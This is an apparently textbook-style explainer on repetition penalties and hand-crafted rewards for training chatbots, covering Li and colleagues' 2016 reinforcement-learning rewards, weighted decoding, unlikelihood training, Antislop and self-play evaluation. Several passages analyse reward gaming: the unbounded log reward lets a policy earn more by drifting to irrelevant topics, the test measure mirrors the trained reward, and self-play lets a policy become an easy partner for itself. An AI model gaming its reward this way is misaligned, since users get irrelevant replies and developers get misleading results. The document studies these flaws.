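| 0.1 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |

A word-for-word repeat gets a reward of zero, and the reward grows as the turns become less alike. "See you later" followed by "Bye for now" could also get a low reward if the encoder gives the two farewells similar vectors.

The paper prints the formula with an extra cosine. After the second equals sign, it takes the cosine of (hᵢ · hᵢ₊₁) / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hᵢ₊₁‖), although that fraction is already the cosine similarity. This must be a misprint, since the text describes the reward as the negative log of the cosine similarity. Training with the printed formula would encourage repetition instead of discouraging it, because the reward would be about 0.62 for identical turns, 0.48 at a similarity of 0.9 and 0.005 at 0.1.

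The logarithm in the corrected formula is undefined when the cosine similarity is zero or negative, and the paper gives no rule for such cases. The reward also grows without limit as the similarity approaches zero from above, so one unusual pair of turns could earn more than several ordinary good ones.

The logarithm also gives the largest rewards for reducing similarity where repetition is least of a problem. Reducing the similarity of a near-copy from 0.9 to 0.8 adds only 0.12 to the reward, while reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 0.69, although turns with a similarity of 0.2 are hardly repetitive. The policy therefore gains most by moving even further from what it said before, for example by changing the subject. Li and colleagues noticed that their trained policy sometimes moved to a less relevant topic, and they describe a trade-off between relevance and avoiding repetition. Their coherence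 reward, which has twice the weight of the repetition penalty, discourages such changes of subject.

A simple alternative would be 1 − cos(hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁), which is defined for every pair of non-zero vectors, never exceeds 2, and changes linearly with cosine similarity. It would still penalise a speaker for repeating a phone number when asked, because neither formula includes the request made between the two turns.

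### A loop the reward can catch, and one it cannot

Li and colleagues illustrate the need for the reward with a conversation between two copies of their earlier mutual-information model. One speaker asks where the other is going, and the other says to the restroom. The first speaker says "See you later," and the two then keep exchanging that same farewell.

The first two farewells are natural. The information-flow reward does not penalise them for matching each other, because it compares each turn only with the same speaker's previous turn. From the third farewell onwards, each speaker repeats their previous turn exactly, so the cosine similarity is 1 and the reward is 0, its lowest possible value.

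Given the same opening question, the policy trained on all three rewards produced a livelier conversation. One speaker says they are going to the police station, the other offers to come along, and the first answers, "No, no, no, no, you're not going anywhere." The repeated "no" adds emphasis, and the reward doesn't penalize it because it doesn't measure repetition within a turn.

The trained policy could still get stuck in a longer loop. In one simulated conversation, the first speaker gives their name as Daniel, and the second asks, "How old are you?" The first answers, "Twelve. What's your name?" The second is also called Daniel and, when asked their age, also says twelve and asks for the first speaker's name, which restarts the exchange. Each speaker keeps repeating the same three turns.

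The information-flow reward does not penalize this loop because no speaker says the same thing twice in a row. For example, "Daniel." differs from "Twelve. What's your name?" To detect the loop, the reward would have to compare each turn with the one three places back in the same speaker's list of turns.

Li and colleagues attribute the loop to the short history they used. This affected the policy as well as the reward. The policy's input was only the two preceding turns, so "Daniel." followed by "How old are you?" gave it the same input the first time and the fifth. Even if the reward had penalised the repetition, the policy could not have learned to answer differently the fifth time. Training conversations also lasted at most five turns, while each speaker in the loop returns to the same line only after six.

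The researchers' test for repetition has the same gap. They ended a simulated conversation when two consecutive turns from one speaker shared more than 80% of their words. The name-and-age loop would never trigger this test, so it would count as a conversation that was still going well.

### Blocking phrases during generation

A developer can also reduce repetition without retraining the model by changing how it picks words. In n-gram blocking, the program blocks any word that would complete an n-gram it has already used. If n is two and the chatbot has asked "Do you have any pets?", it cannot write "do you" again in that conversation.

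This guarantees that no bigram appears twice, but many good sentences share bigrams. "Do you like music?" can be a new question even if "do you" has already appeared. A café chatbot that could not reuse the customer's bigrams would have trouble confirming an order for "two large oat lattes". Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) make the same objection in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, arguing that blocking removes repetition that people would naturally produce.

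See and colleagues used a more flexible method called weighted decoding. At each step, the program scores every possible next word w as

score(w) = score so far + log p(w) + Σ wᵢ fᵢ(w)

Each feature fᵢ describes some property of the word, and its weight wᵢ sets how much that property matters. One feature equals 1 if the word would complete a bigram from the chatbot's earlier turns and 0 otherwise. A negative weight makes such words less likely, and a weight of minus infinity blocks them.

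The penalty is much larger for a repeated question than for a new one that begins the same way. With a weight of −3.5, asking "Do you have any pets" again lowers the score by 14 points because it repeats four bigrams. Asking "Do you like music" lowers it by only 3.5 because it repeats only "do you". If "you" has a log-probability of −0.1 after "Do" and the best alternative has −4.0, the penalty lowers "you" to −3.6, so it remains the most likely next word.

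The penalty still discourages common openings somewhat. In a separate experiment, See and colleagues trained the chatbot to ask questions at a chosen rate. When they set the rate to 100% and added the repetition penalty, only 79.67% of replies contained a question, because the penalty discouraged phrases such as "do you" and "what is". They then let the program write its candidate replies without the bigram penalty and used the penalty only to choose among the finished candidates. This raised the share of replies containing a question to 99.54%, but the share of bigrams repeated from earlier turns rose from 1.27% to 7.64%.

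They also tried to train the network to control repetition. They labelled each human reply by how repetitive it was, so that they could later ask for the least repetitive kind. This failed because people's conversations contained too few repetitive replies to learn from.

### What people thought of the less repetitive chatbot

See and colleagues asked crowd workers to talk with 28 versions of their chatbot for six turns and then answer questions about the conversation. More than 100 people rated each version. The conversations followed the PersonaChat task, in which two speakers receive short invented personalities and try to get to know each other.

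The table gives the results for different weights on bigrams from the chatbot's own earlier turns. People rated how well the chatbot avoided repetition from 1 to 3, and its engagingness, based on how much they enjoyed the conversation, from 1 to 4. The researchers adjusted the ratings for differences between raters and estimated the uncertainty of each at about 0.1.

| Weight | Repeated bigrams | Avoiding repetition | Engagingness |
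|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.85% | 2.08 | 2.29 |
| −0.5 | 19.70% | 2.62 | 2.54 |
| −1.25 | 4.62% | 2.78 | 2.82 |
| −3.5 | 0.75% | 2.83 | 2.93 |
| Minus infinity | 0% | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Human partner | 4.65% | 2.79 | 3.04 |

Reducing repetition made conversations much more enjoyable. See and colleagues conclude that an aggressive setting, which repeated less than people do, worked best. The ratings support this conclusion only weakly, because most of the improvement came from reducing repetition to the human level, and the differences among the three strongest settings are about as large as the uncertainty.

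The researchers then built a version with a weight of −3.5 that also never reused its own content words (those other than very common words such as "the"). It beat the original on all eight qualities they measured. Its rating for seeming human rose from 1.71 to 2.40, but real people scored 3.35. A further version blocked all bigrams repeated within a reply or from the partner. People rated it 2.97 for engagingness and 2.62 for seeming human, both slightly higher than the previous version. Blocking the partner's phrases therefore did no visible harm in these conversations between strangers, who didn't need to repeat details back to each other as they would when confirming an order.

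See and colleagues started from the version with blocked content words when they experimented with specificity and question-asking. They added a weight that favored rare words to make replies more specific, and they trained the network with a setting for how often it should ask questions.

| Version | Engagingness | Interestingness | Listening | Making sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition control only | 2.82 | 2.84 | 3.10 | 3.58 |
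| Some preference for rare words | 2.96 | 2.94 | 3.20 | 3.54 |
| Strong preference for rare words | 2.39 | 2.49 | 2.47 | 2.87 |
| Questions in 66% of replies | 2.99 | 2.92 | 3.11 | 3.47 |
| Questions in 99.5% of replies | 2.74 | 2.74 | 3.00 | 3.45 |
| Human partner | 3.04 | 2.92 | 3.32 | 3.68 |

A modest preference for rare words seems to help, though the gains in this table are small compared with the uncertainty. A direct comparison gives clearer evidence. When people read two conversations and chose the more interesting speaker, they picked the version with some preference for rare words 75.5% of the time.

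Weighting the preference too heavily produces nonsense. When someone said they were studying law, the ordinary chatbot answered, "That sounds like a lot of fun!" With a weight of 3, it added a question about how long they had been studying. With a weight of 7, it replied, "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test." With a weight of 10, it produced a string of unrelated words from several languages.

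The results on questions matter for the ease-of-answering reward, which encourages a policy to end its turns with questions. The most engaging version asked a question in about two-thirds of its replies, more than twice the human rate of 28.8%. The version that people rated the best listener asked one in about 49%. When the chatbot asked a question in 99.5% of its replies, people found it less engaging, but only 11.9% of raters said it asked too many. Asking users whether a chatbot asks too many questions may therefore miss the problem. See and colleagues add that people might have less patience for constant questions outside a task that tells them to get to know each other.

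### Unlikelihood training

Weighted decoding leaves the network's own probabilities unchanged, but Welleck and colleagues argue that these probabilities are the underlying problem. They trained a transformer to continue passages of text and had it always choose the most probable word. On average, 43% of the n-grams in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

They give two reasons why likelihood training allows this. First, the loss depends little on which word is ranked most probable. If the correct word has a probability of 0.45 and a repeated word has 0.50, the loss is fairly low, but greedy search picks the repeated word. Second, the network trains on human text, not on text containing its own mistakes. Once it has repeated a phrase, it has to continue from a text unlike those in its training data.

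Unlikelihood training adds a term that directly lowers the probability of unwanted words, called negative candidates. The loss at each step is

L = −log p(correct word) − α Σ log(1 − p(c))

where the sum runs over the negative candidates c, and α sets the strength of the new term. In the basic version, the candidates are all the words that have already appeared, except the correct next word.

Suppose the training text is "the cat sat on the mat" and the network is about to predict "mat". The negative candidates are "the", "cat", "sat" and "on". If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, that word adds −log(1 − 0.5), or 0.69, to the loss when α is 1. At 0.9 it would add 2.30, and at 0.1 only 0.11.

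These are the same numbers as in the table for the information-flow reward, but they apply at opposite levels of repetition. The unlikelihood loss is steepest when the model is almost certain to repeat a word and flattens as repetition becomes unlikely, whereas the information-flow reward is steepest when two turns have almost nothing in common.

Unlike blocking, the rule about the correct word also protects useful repetition. When the network predicts the second "the" in the example, "the" is not a negative candidate, because the writer repeated it. *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (2023) gives a version for conversation, in which the negative candidates include words from the preceding text as well as from the reply so far. If the recorded reply repeats an order to confirm it, the loss doesn't penalise a word of the order at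 the point where the speaker repeats that word.

This basic version still trains only on human text. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a second stage, in which the network generates its own continuation and the loss penalises every word that belongs to a repeated n-gram. They mixed these updates equally with ordinary ones, and fewer than 1,500 updates were enough to reduce repetition substantially. This stage avoids the shortage of repetitive human examples that stopped See and colleagues, because the network's own text contains plenty of repetition. However, it no longer protects useful repetition, because a continuation generated by the network has no correct next word.

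In the second stage, the network learns from its own output, as in reinforcement learning. But the unlikelihood loss applies only to the repeated words, not to the whole reply.

Welleck and colleagues report that the resulting text was less repetitive and less dull, and that the network predicted human text no worse than before. Human judges preferred its text, generated with ordinary beam search, to text from a likelihood-trained network that used either n-gram blocking or nucleus sampling, which draws words at random from the most probable ones. The researchers take the new loss's success as evidence that the likelihood objective is a main cause of repetition. That inference is weaker than the result, because the new loss could reduce repetition even if the likelihood objective weren't a main cause. Weighted decoding also reduced repetition sharply, without changing the training.

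*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), by Margaret Li and colleagues, applied the method to conversation. Chatbots repeated themselves less, copied less from the preceding conversation and used more rare words, which brought their word use closer to that of people. The researchers also trained the model to make examples that people had labelled as contradictions less likely, which improved consistency. The method can therefore discourage any kind of bad reply for which a developer has examples, including kinds that no word-matching rule could find.

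### Repetition penalties in recent training

Developers still write repetition penalties by hand, even when a language model supplies the rest of the reward. Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to pursue goals in simulated social situations such as negotiations. An LLM judge scored each reply for its progress towards the goal or for how well it followed a planned strategy. The researchers then multiplied that score by

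1 − ROUGE-2 F1(new turn, own previous turn)

ROUGE-2 F1 combines the share of the new turn's bigrams that appear in the old turn with the share of the old turn's bigrams that appear in the new one. It ranges from 0 for no shared bigrams to 1 for identical turns, so the multiplier also stays between 0 and 1.

Multiplying has an advantage over adding. In a weighted sum, such as the one Li and colleagues used, a policy can make up for a poor reply by making it very different from its last one. With multiplication, a reply with a judge's score of 0 gets 0 even if it is completely new.

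Counting bigrams can still penalize the wrong reply. Suppose a buyer says "I can offer you twenty dollars" and next time says "I can offer you thirty dollars". Each sentence has five bigrams and they share three, so ROUGE-2 F1 is 0.6 and the multiplier is 0.4. If the judge gives the higher offer 0.8, its final reward is 0.32. Now suppose the buyer instead says "I'm not going above twenty", and the judge gives it 0.5. This reply repeats the old offer in new words but shares no bigrams with it, so it keeps the full 0.5 and training would favor it over the higher offer.

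The penalty made a small difference to the results. When Wang and colleagues removed it, the average score for achieving the goal fell from 7.63 to 7.59 out of 10, and the overall score, an average over seven social qualities, fell from 3.69 to 3.53. GPT-4o gave both scores. Removing the goal reward lowered them more, to 7.21 and 3.30. The comparison doesn't count how often the model repeated itself, so it shows little about how well the penalty reduced repetition. Like the 2016 penalty, it also checks only one turn back, so it would miss the name-and-age loop.

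A repetition penalty can matter far more when another part of the reward encourages long output. *Optimizing Inference-Time Compute for Medical Reasoning via Uncertainty Quantification* (Rui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes training models to reason briefly about easy medical questions and at greater length about hard ones. When a model answered a hard question wrongly, part of its reward increased with length, to encourage exploration. Without a penalty on repeated n-grams, a Llama model repeated itself until it reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, and its accuracy was 13.3%. With the penalty, its answers averaged 64 tokens and its accuracy was 55.6%. Qwen models trained with the same length reward did not need the penalty, and the researchers don't know why.

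### Stock phrases across conversations

If a chatbot names the heroine Elara in many separate conversations, readers will notice the repetition only after seeing several of the stories. A penalty that compares turns within one conversation cannot detect it. Stock phrases can have several causes, including a reward model that happens to score certain openings higher.

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, find such phrases by comparing a model's writing with people's. They collect 2,000 stories from the model and calculate, for each word or phrase,

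ρ = frequency in the model's text / frequency in human text

Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people did. It used the word sequence "heart hammered ribs", counted after very common words were removed, 1,192 times as often. Some models also used sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" 6.3 times as often as people. Models from the same family had similar habits, but the families differed, so each family needs its own list of overused expressions.

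A phrase with a high ratio can still be rare. If a name appears once in 100 million words of human text, a ratio of 85,513 means about 855 uses per million words. For a name a hundred times rarer, the same ratio means fewer than nine. The sentence pattern has a much lower ratio but could be more noticeable, because it can appear in writing on any subject.

The simplest remedy, banning the first token of each phrase, badly harms the writing. If a model writes "catatonic" as "cat" followed by "atonic", banning "catatonic" this way also blocks every other word that starts with the token "cat". With 8,000 banned patterns, writing quality fell from about 68 to 28 out of 100.

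Paech and colleagues' sampler instead acts only after a whole banned phrase has appeared. It goes back to the phrase's first token, multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), and samples again. The strength s runs from 0, which allows the phrase, to 1, which effectively bans it.

Values of s in between let the model use a listed phrase when it has no good alternative. In the researchers' example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. "Tapestry" is on the list and at one point has a probability of 0.99, while the next most likely word, "Mural", has 0.0005. With s at 0.2, the probability of "Tapestry" falls to 0.0099. The sampler excludes any word with less than a tenth of the most likely word's probability, so it still excludes "Mural" and keeps "Tapestry". With s at 0.4, the probability of "Tapestry" would fall to about 0.0001, below that of "Mural".

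In tests with stories, a strength of 0.4 removed 90% of the listed phrases from ordinary writing but let the model use them when prompted to. Full strength removed all of them without lowering writing quality. Because the program keeps going back to rewrite, it produced text 69% more slowly with 1,000 patterns and 96% more slowly with 8,000.

To avoid this delay, the researchers also trained the model to prefer alternatives to stock phrases. Each training example stops just before a stock phrase would begin. For a story that has reached "Princess", the rejected next token might be "Elara", and the preferred ones "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". Training raises the preferred tokens' scores relative to the rejected token's and keeps all other tokens' scores close to their original values. Once a preferred token leads the rejected one by a set margin, training stops trying to widen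 the gap between them.

Paech and colleagues compared this method, which they call final token preference optimization (FTPO), with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on pairs of better and worse text. The results for Gemma 3 12B with 8,000 banned patterns were:

| Training | Patterns removed | Writing quality | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
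| FTPO | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

In a separate test, removing the margin raised the share of patterns eliminated from 85% to 98%, but writing quality fell from 68 to 20. A penalty on repetition therefore needs a point at which it stops, which the information-flow reward lacks.

GPT-5 rated the writing quality, and Paech and colleagues call for repeating the study with human raters. The method was also less effective on Llama 3.3 70B, where it removed 66% of the patterns. A list of phrases can only catch particular wordings. A model that can no longer write about a heart hammering against ribs might instead describe a pulse pounding in someone's ears in every story, and nobody would notice the new phrase until someone counted repeated phrases again.

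## Combining the rewards and training on simulated conversations

Neither the ease-of-answering reward nor the repetition penalty depends on what the other person just said, so a policy trained on them alone could answer every message with an easy question about something else. Li and colleagues therefore added a coherence reward, which measures how well a reply fits the conversation, and gave it as much weight as the other two combined.

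### Measuring fit in both directions

The coherence reward for a reply a is

r₃ = (1/N(a)) log p(a | p, q) + (1/N(q)) log p_backward(q | a)

where q is the message the chatbot is answering, p is the turn before it, and N(a) and N(q) are the numbers of words in a and q. The first term is the average log-probability per word of the reply, given the two preceding turns. It is low for replies that are ungrammatical or out of place. The second term comes from a separate network, trained with messages and replies swapped, and is low when the reply gives little clue to the message. These are the two terms of the mutual-information score from 2015, now equally weighted and corrected for the length of both texts. Neither can rise above zero, so r₃ can't either.

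Suppose a chatbot's last turn was "Oh, really?" and the other person answers, "Yes, I start a pottery class on Monday." With invented numbers, three possible replies might score as follows:

| Reply | Reply given the context | Message given the reply | r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What will you make first?" | −2.0 | −2.5 | −4.5 |
| "Oh, right." | −1.0 | −3.2 | −4.2 |
| "Do you own a boat?" | −3.4 | −3.6 | −7.0 |

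The question about the boat scores poorly in both directions, but the dull reply scores slightly higher than the engaged one because its high probability outweighs its vagueness. The coherence reward can keep a policy on the subject without making it interesting, so all three rewards are needed.

### Adding the three rewards

The total reward is a weighted sum:

r = 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃

Here r₁ is the ease-of-answering reward and r₂ is the information-flow reward, the negative logarithm of the cosine similarity between the chatbot's new turn and its previous one. The next table completes the invented example, and its last row repeats the question about the boat with a much lower cosine similarity.

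| Reply | r₁ | Cosine | r₂ | r₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What will you make first?" | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | −4.5 | −1.45 |
| "Oh, right." | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.11 | −4.2 | −1.87 |
| "Do you own a boat?" | 3.0 | 0.05 | 3.00 | −7.0 | −2.00 |
| "Do you own a boat?" | 3.0 | 0.001 | 6.91 | −7.0 | −1.02 |

In the first three rows, the sum works as intended and the engaged reply gets the highest total, although "Oh, right." scores higher on coherence and the boat question scores higher on the other two rewards. In the last row, the boat question gets the highest total. It is no more relevant than before, but its vector now has almost nothing in common with the vector for "Oh, really?"

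The weights determine how much relevance the policy can trade for novelty. Each time the policy halves the cosine similarity, r₂ rises by 0.69 and the total by 0.17. This offsets a fall of 0.35 in r₃, which corresponds to a drop of about 30% in the reply's average probability per word. Since the policy can keep halving the cosine, a large enough gain in novelty can offset any loss of relevance. In this example, the boat question earns a higher total reward than the engaged reply once the cosine falls below about 0.006.

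The unbounded logarithm is a plausible reason for the topic drift that Li and colleagues noticed in their trained policy, but they did not report how often such low similarities occurred or compare different weights. If the bounded penalty 1 − cosine replaced r₂, the boat question would total −2.50 even at a cosine of 0.001, well below the engaged reply's −1.50.

Multiplying scores, as Wang and colleagues did for their repetition penalty, also stops a policy from making up for a bad reply with high scores on other measures. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) uses this method to train models that simulate users. The reward adds up scores for covering the user's task, sounding natural and ending the conversation properly, then multiplies the sum by a quality score of 1 or 0. This wouldn't work with the 2016 rewards as they stand, because their totals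 are usually negative, as in the table, and multiplying a bad reply's total by zero would raise it above the negative totals of better replies.

### Three stages of training

Li and colleagues began with the network they had trained on subtitles, but they did not train it on simulated conversations right away. A policy learns only from replies it produces, and this network produced mostly dull ones, so there would have been few good replies to reinforce.

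The second stage made the replies more varied. The policy generated candidate replies to messages from the data, and the forward and backward networks scored each one for mutual information, which served as the reward. In 2015 the researchers had used mutual information only to choose among finished replies, but now they trained the policy to favor high-scoring replies as it wrote. Like Ranzato and colleagues, they first applied the reward only to the end of each reply, then gradually extended it to the whole reply.

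In the third stage, two copies of the policy talked to each other. Each simulated conversation opened with a message from the subtitles, which the researchers took from their selection of messages unlikely to draw a dull reply. They wanted to avoid openings such as "why?", because it is unclear how a conversation could continue from there. The first copy replied to the opening, the second copy read both messages and wrote the next turn, and they continued to alternate.

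The policy generated five candidate replies at each step. Conversations lasted two turns at first and later up to five. The limit kept computation manageable, since five candidates at each of five turns already allow 3,125 different conversations from one opening.

Simulation lets the reward reach beyond the current turn. The update for each reply uses the total reward of the whole conversation:

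∇J ≈ Σᵢ ∇log p(aᵢ | pᵢ, qᵢ) × Σⱼ r(aⱼ)

Both sums run over all the turns. Suppose one reply earns −1.5 and leads to a turn that earns −2.6, while another earns −1.7 and leads to a turn that earns −1.3. The first reply scores higher on its own, but the two-turn totals are −4.1 and −3.0, so training favours the second. As printed, the formula also credits each reply with rewards from earlier turns. This adds noise but leaves the average update unchanged, because a reply can't affect what came before it.

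### What the tests found

The researchers compared the trained policy with the original likelihood model and with the mutual-information model from 2015. They measured the length of simulated conversations from 1,000 opening messages, the variety of the replies, and BLEU on 2,500 message-reply pairs.

| Model | Simulated turns | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.68 | 0.0062 | 0.015 | 1.17 |
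| Mutual information | 3.40 | 0.011 | 0.031 | 1.44 |
| Trained on all three rewards | 4.48 | 0.017 | 0.041 | 1.28 |

The trained policy had the longest conversations and the most varied replies. Its BLEU score was below the mutual-information model's but above the likelihood model's. Li and colleagues had expected a lower BLEU score because they trained the policy to maximize future reward rather than to predict the next turn, and they left the metric out of their main results. BLEU scores match human judgments of single replies poorly, so differences this small are weak evidence about quality.

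Crowd workers then compared the trained policy with the mutual-information model. They judged 500 items in each single-reply test and 200 simulated conversations of five turns each, with three judges per item.

| Question put to the judges | Trained policy | Mutual information | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which single reply is better? | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Which single reply is easier to respond to? | 52% | 23% | 25% |
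| Which whole conversation is better? | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The four-point lead on single replies could easily be chance, because its margin of error is between four and eight points, depending on how independent the judges' votes were. The 60-point lead on whole conversations is too large to put down to chance. This pattern makes sense if the older model's main fault was getting stuck repeating itself. "See you later" is a good reply the first time, and a judge who sees only one turn can't know that the model will repeat it three more times.

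The comparison doesn't show which part of the training helped. The tests compared the final policy with the older reranking method, but nobody tested the policy after the second stage, when it had been trained using mutual information but had not yet talked to a copy of itself. Some of the improvement may therefore come from that stage, and the ease-of-answering reward and the repetition penalty may have contributed less than the table suggests.

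### A measure close to the reward

The researchers counted the turns in a simulated conversation until either speaker used one of eight dull phrases or failed the repetition test, which allows a word overlap of up to 80%. They also kept every conversation under eight turns so that endless loops could not inflate the average number of turns.

This rule closely resembles the rewards the policy was trained on. The ease-of-answering reward also uses a list of eight dull phrases, presumably the same ones, and the repetition penalty also compares consecutive turns by the same speaker. A policy that learned to avoid those phrases and vary its wording would have longer conversations under this rule, even if they were no better. For instance, it could say "I haven't a clue" instead of "I have no idea", and the rule would not end the conversation.

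The result still has some value. The reward penalises turns that a fixed network predicts will invite a dull phrase, while the test checks whether the policy actually uses one, so the longer conversations show that the training carried over from predicted replies to real ones. The measure also picks up improvements that nobody had trained for directly, since the mutual-information model held longer conversations than the likelihood model without being trained on either reward.

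The gain was also modest. Both of the trained policy's sample conversations in the paper still reach "I don't know what you are talking about". One reaches it on the seventh turn, after the exchange about the police station. The other starts from "How old are you?" and reaches it on the fifth turn, one turn later than the mutual-information model did from the same opening. The average difference between the two models is also one turn.

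The human judgements are independent of the counting rule to varying degrees. For ease of responding, people judged the same quality that r₁ was written to capture. *Teaching Machines to Converse* reports that the crowd workers were told consistent answers would earn a bonus, which may have encouraged them to look for an obvious cue such as a question mark.

Distinct-1 and distinct-2 do not depend on the ending rule either, but nonsense could score as well on them as sense. The judges' preference when comparing whole conversations is the best evidence in the study, because they decided for themselves what counted as better. But they read conversations between two copies of the policy, at the same length as in training, and no person in the study talked to the chatbot.

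### Talking to a copy and talking to people

Xu, Wu and Wu (2018), in *Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts*, did have people talk with the chatbots. They rebuilt the 2016 system and trained it on Chinese forum discussions. Native speakers rated 14.2% of its replies as both relevant and interesting, compared with 4.4% for an ordinary sequence-to-sequence model. But another model, which used no reinforcement learning, reached 18.0%.

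Five testers then held 100 conversations each with the rebuilt system, stopping when they felt the conversation couldn't continue or when the chatbot repeated itself. These conversations averaged 4.54 turns, about the same as the 4.36 turns when the system talked to a copy of itself. The similar lengths give some support to the simulation, but the testers never talked to the ordinary model, so we can't tell from the study whether the three rewards made conversations with people longer.

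Xu and colleagues also built a system of their own, in which the policy chooses only what kind of turn comes next. It can stay on the subject or switch, and can do either with a statement, a question or an answer. A separate network, which they kept fixed during reinforcement learning, writes the words, so the policy cannot drift into gibberish. Its reward for a choice is

r = 0.67 × expected length + 0.33 × expected relevance

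To estimate both quantities, the researchers simulated ten continuations of the conversation, each up to 20 turns long. Length matters more than it appears from the weights, because if relevance runs from 0 to 1, one extra turn adds more to the reward than the largest possible improvement in relevance.

The policy learned to change the subject more often, doing so in 94.4% of its simulated conversations after reinforcement learning, up from 65.4% before. The share of its replies that were relevant and interesting rose from 24.4% to 27.3%, but the share that were irrelevant, ungrammatical or senseless also rose, from 27.9% to 34.1%. Topic drift can therefore arise without a penalty on repetition, whenever changing the subject is the easiest way to keep a conversation going.

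Changing the subject isn't always a fault. Of 500 forum conversations that Xu and colleagues had people label, 78.2% contained at least one switch, and people stayed with a subject for an average of 3.39 turns. In one example, someone mentions seeing the sunset from the Great Wall, and the other person replies that the wall was very crowded when they last went. A reward that only measures the distance between two turns would give that reply the same score as a sudden question about boats.

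The simulation also made the new system look better than it was. Its conversations averaged 7.87 turns with a copy of itself but only 5.58 with people. Reinforcement learning had added about half a turn to the simulated conversations and about a third of a turn to those with people.

Simulated conversations can still be useful for comparing chatbots. In *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019) had 12 chatbots talk to themselves and scored the conversations on features such as positive emotion, similarity of meaning and question-asking. For each bot, they fitted the weights of these features to ratings from people who had chatted with the other 11. The scores correlated with people's ratings of the bots at more than 0.7, while earlier automatic metrics stayed below 0.5. With only 12 chatbots, the true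 correlation could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.9.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn against using the same score as a training reward when one model writes both sides. They don't spell out the danger, but a policy that can raise its reward by changing either speaker can learn to be an undemanding partner for itself, which won't help when a person takes over the other side. They suggest pairing the policy with an outside model or a fixed copy, or adding a network trained to distinguish real conversations from generated ones. The 2016 system took part of this precaution, since a fixed network predicted the dull replies, but both speakers changed together.

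Researchers still train models on simulated conversations. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a single model plays every participant, and the reward depends only on the outcome of the finished conversation. Long simulated conversations are still unreliable, even though language models are now much better. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two models held conversations starting from 50 different sentences, and in 35 of them the models were repeating each other within 25 turns. Some of the other conversations drifted off topic.

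A model that talks only to itself is also exposed to a narrow range of conversation. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, its turns moved towards a style particular to that model, whatever the topic. Claude Haiku, for example, tended to comment on the conversation itself. When two different models debated, each usually moved part of the way towards the other's style, and the two models' final turns were on average 24% closer together than when each had debated its own copy. A model's behaviour with its copy therefore may not reliably predict its behaviour with other partners. The study didn't include human partners, who vary far more than a handful of models do.

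### Covering a passage and answering the question

Li and colleagues call the hand-written reward the fundamental problem with their approach, because no such formula can cover everything that matters in an ideal conversation. Their three measures are easy to compute and capture some of what matters, but the researchers would have preferred rewards from people. According to the dissertation, human rewards are expensive and hard to collect on a large scale. Its next chapter instead describes training a second network to tell human replies from generated ones, and rewarding the chatbot for replies that pass as human.

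In *Learning as Conversation*, Cai, Wan and colleagues (2022) tested more directly what happens when one of two hand-chosen rewards is missing. They trained a "teacher" chatbot to convey the contents of a short text through conversation. In training, it talked with a "student" chatbot that had not seen the text. Unlike in the 2016 system, the student did not change while the teacher learned.

The first reward measures coverage, as the amount that a new reply adds to the word overlap between the conversation and the text:

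R_cov = ROUGE-1(text, conversation with the new reply) − ROUGE-1(text, conversation so far)

If the overlap rises from 0.30 to 0.42, the reply gets a reward of 0.12. Repeating a sentence adds nothing new from the text, so this reward also discourages repetition.

The second reward measures coherence, using a network that estimates the probability that a reply fits the conversation. The researchers trained it on human conversations, treating each real reply as coherent and any later reply from the same conversation as incoherent. The network classified 82.1% of new examples correctly, but always answering "incoherent" would have done nearly as well, because 75.8% of those examples were incoherent.

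The teacher's total reward was 0.7 × coverage + 0.3 × coherence. As in the 2016 sum, the weights don't directly show how much each part matters. Over three turns on news articles, the finished teacher covered about 0.22 of the text per turn, which added about 0.15 to the total, while a reply's coherence could change the total by up to 0.3. The researchers also ran three batches of ordinary likelihood training for every batch of reinforcement learning, because the rewards alone would have led to garbled sentences.

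Twenty-four people chatted with four versions of the teacher chatbot. They then tried to fill in words missing from sentences in the original text, using only what the chatbot had told them. They also rated the conversation from 1 to 3 for coherence and from 0 to 3 overall.

| Training | Gaps filled (news) | Coherence (news) | Overall, Wikipedia | Overall, news | Overall, research papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
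| No reward | 28% | 2.28 | 1.84 | 1.87 | 1.40 |
| Coverage only | 59% | 2.14 | 2.12 | 2.37 | 1.96 |
| Coherence only | 40% | 2.40 | 2.34 | 1.93 | 1.25 |
| Both | 53% | 2.57 | 2.37 | 2.53 | 2.09 |

When trained only on the coverage reward, the teacher copied out the text whatever the user said. Asked what Concorde was famous for, it answered, "First flown in 1969, Concorde entered service in 1976 and operated for 27 years." When trained only on the coherence reward, it addressed the question but got the facts wrong, replying that Concorde "is famous for the speed of sound at Mach 2.04". The version trained on both rewards correctly said that Concorde was famous for flying at more than twice the speed of sound.

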